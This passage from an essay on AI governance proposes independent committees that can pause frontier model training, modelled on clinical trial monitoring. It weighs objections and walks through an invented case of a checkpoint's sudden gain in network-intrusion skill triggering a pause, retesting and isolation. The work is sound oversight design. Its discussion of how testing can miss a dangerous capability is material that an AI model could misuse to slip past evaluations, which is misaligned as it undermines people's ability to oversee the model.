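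At least one company that would be subject to such a power now supports it. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder. Until a law creates this power, developers could sign contracts that allow an outside body to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour starting this way, as the New York banks did when they supervised one another before the US had a central bank. But they concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A company that would lose years of work if stopped could withdraw, restructure, or move the work abroad.

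Enforcement is the feature of medical trial monitoring most worth copying, but it is the least ready in AI. A powerful regulator also creates risks. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish companies that are out of political favour. Limits on how officials use the reports, appeals to a court, and a law that expires unless the legislature renews it would reduce these risks.

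### Objections and replies

Trial committees usually meet a few times a year, which is too slow when an AI agent can break into a company in a weekend. The pause should therefore come before the meeting, as in first-in-human trials. The committee then only needs to be quick enough to avoid wasting the developer's time. Organisations can also become much faster with practice. In 1959, the US government set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, and that the State Department runs exercises aiming for under ten minutes. A danger that develops in seconds would still be too fast for any committee, and requires automatic controls on what the model can reach.

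The shortage of experts is harder to solve. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and many of the people who do know them work for AI companies. But a committee could have just one or two specialists in AI risk, alongside a security expert, a biologist and a statistician, and rely on the outside analyst for technical detail. Ellenberg doubted that one organisation could find suitable members for every drug trial, but the AI industry is small enough that a single panel could serve all the leading developers, with members stepping aside from cases in which they have an interest.

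Companies may fear that outsiders will leak their secrets. The plan from Kolt and colleagues reduces this risk by giving each recipient only the information it needs. A committee needs test results, the forecast and a description of what changed in training, but not the model's weights or a copy of the cyberattack that the model devised. Insiders can leak too, as the sponsor of the LIGHT trial did with its results. Still, every extra reader adds some risk, and a leaked report could point attackers to a weakness.

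The objection executives raise most often is that rivals may gain from a pause. This is a weak objection to a short pause. Three days is under 4% of a twelve-week training run, and the company can use its chips for other work during that time. For longer pauses, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only after a set number of companies have signed up, as many treaties do.

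An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, and Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main obstacles to their scheme. They think a shared auditor that notifies each company might help, because the companies wouldn't have to deal with one another directly. Foreign rivals wouldn't be bound by an American agreement. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. That is plausible while the Chinese companies are behind, but it wouldn't stop them from catching up.

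A committee may also make people feel safer than they are. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the public can't distinguish AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones, because the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing. If a committee met regularly but never objected, a company could still cite it in publicity to reassure people.

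Mehta faces the same objection to the early-warning unit, and replies that its measures are provisional, to be tested and corrected in trial runs. This is a fair reply for a pilot project, but the public may mistake them for finished measurements. A committee could guard against this by never certifying that a model is safe, and reporting only whether it had found a reason to stop and what it had been unable to examine. It should also record its decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power. Drills could test the reporting process, with an outside analyst planting a false but alarming result and timing how long it took to reach the committee.

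### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer plans to train a model for twelve weeks. Before starting, it agrees a charter with an independent committee of five. Each week, staff will give the latest checkpoint 100 tasks in breaking into practice computer networks. The written forecast for week five is 12 to 18 successes. A score of 30 or more triggers a 72-hour pause that only the committee can extend, a rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for emergency stops. A model that averages 18 successes would score 30 or more by chance less than once in 200 tests.

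On the Tuesday of week five, the checkpoint completes 41 tasks.

| Hours since the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer sends a one-page report to the duty officer, the outside analyst and the committee's chair at the same time |
| 1 | The duty officer can't show that the score is a mistake, so training stops and staff may use the run's checkpoints only for testing |
| 3 | The analyst gives this week's and last week's checkpoints 400 fresh tasks that the developer's staff have never seen |
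| 22 | This week's checkpoint has completed 148 tasks (37%) and last week's 60 (15%) |
| 24 | The committee questions the engineer and the head of training by video, then talks privately with the analyst |
| 28 | The committee recommends moving the checkpoints to computers with no route to the internet and testing the model on 20 practice networks with working defences |
| 34 | The chief executive accepts in writing, 18 hours before the deadline |
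| 70 | The results from the defended networks arrive |
| 73 | The pause ends unless the committee has extended it |

The engineer doesn't need a manager's permission to send the report. If she had kept quiet, the analyst would still have seen the score in the weekly results, probably a day or so later. The charter would offer less protection if she had noticed an ability that no test measured, because no score would trigger the pause. She could still ask the duty officer for a short halt, but somebody would have to believe her.

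The analyst tests last week's checkpoint with the same tools to find out whether the jump came from training or from a change in the test. Last week's model scores 15%, so training is the likely cause. The current model scores 37% on the second test, slightly below its original 41%, as one would expect when a high score triggered the retest. The committee can then spend its meeting discussing how much damage the model could do instead of arguing about whether the jump is real.

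Suppose the model fails to break into any of the 20 defended networks. It might still be capable of breaking into such networks, because a model that succeeded 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing all 20. But the checkpoints are now isolated, and the developer agrees to test every two days and file a new forecast for the remaining weeks. The committee lets the pause end, and training resumes on Friday, three days behind schedule.

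Now suppose the model breaks into six of the 20. The committee extends the pause by two weeks and asks for a review by outside security specialists. The chief executive refuses, because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under the charter, the committee sends its recommendation, the refusal and the analyst's results to the regulator the same day, and training stays paused while the regulator decides.

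The regulator could side with the company, set conditions for restarting, or order a longer stop. But as of December 2026, no American law gives a regulator clear power to order that stop, and the European Commission's power may not cover a model still in training. Only the charter would keep the training run paused, and if the company broke it, the committee could do little more than sue or go public.
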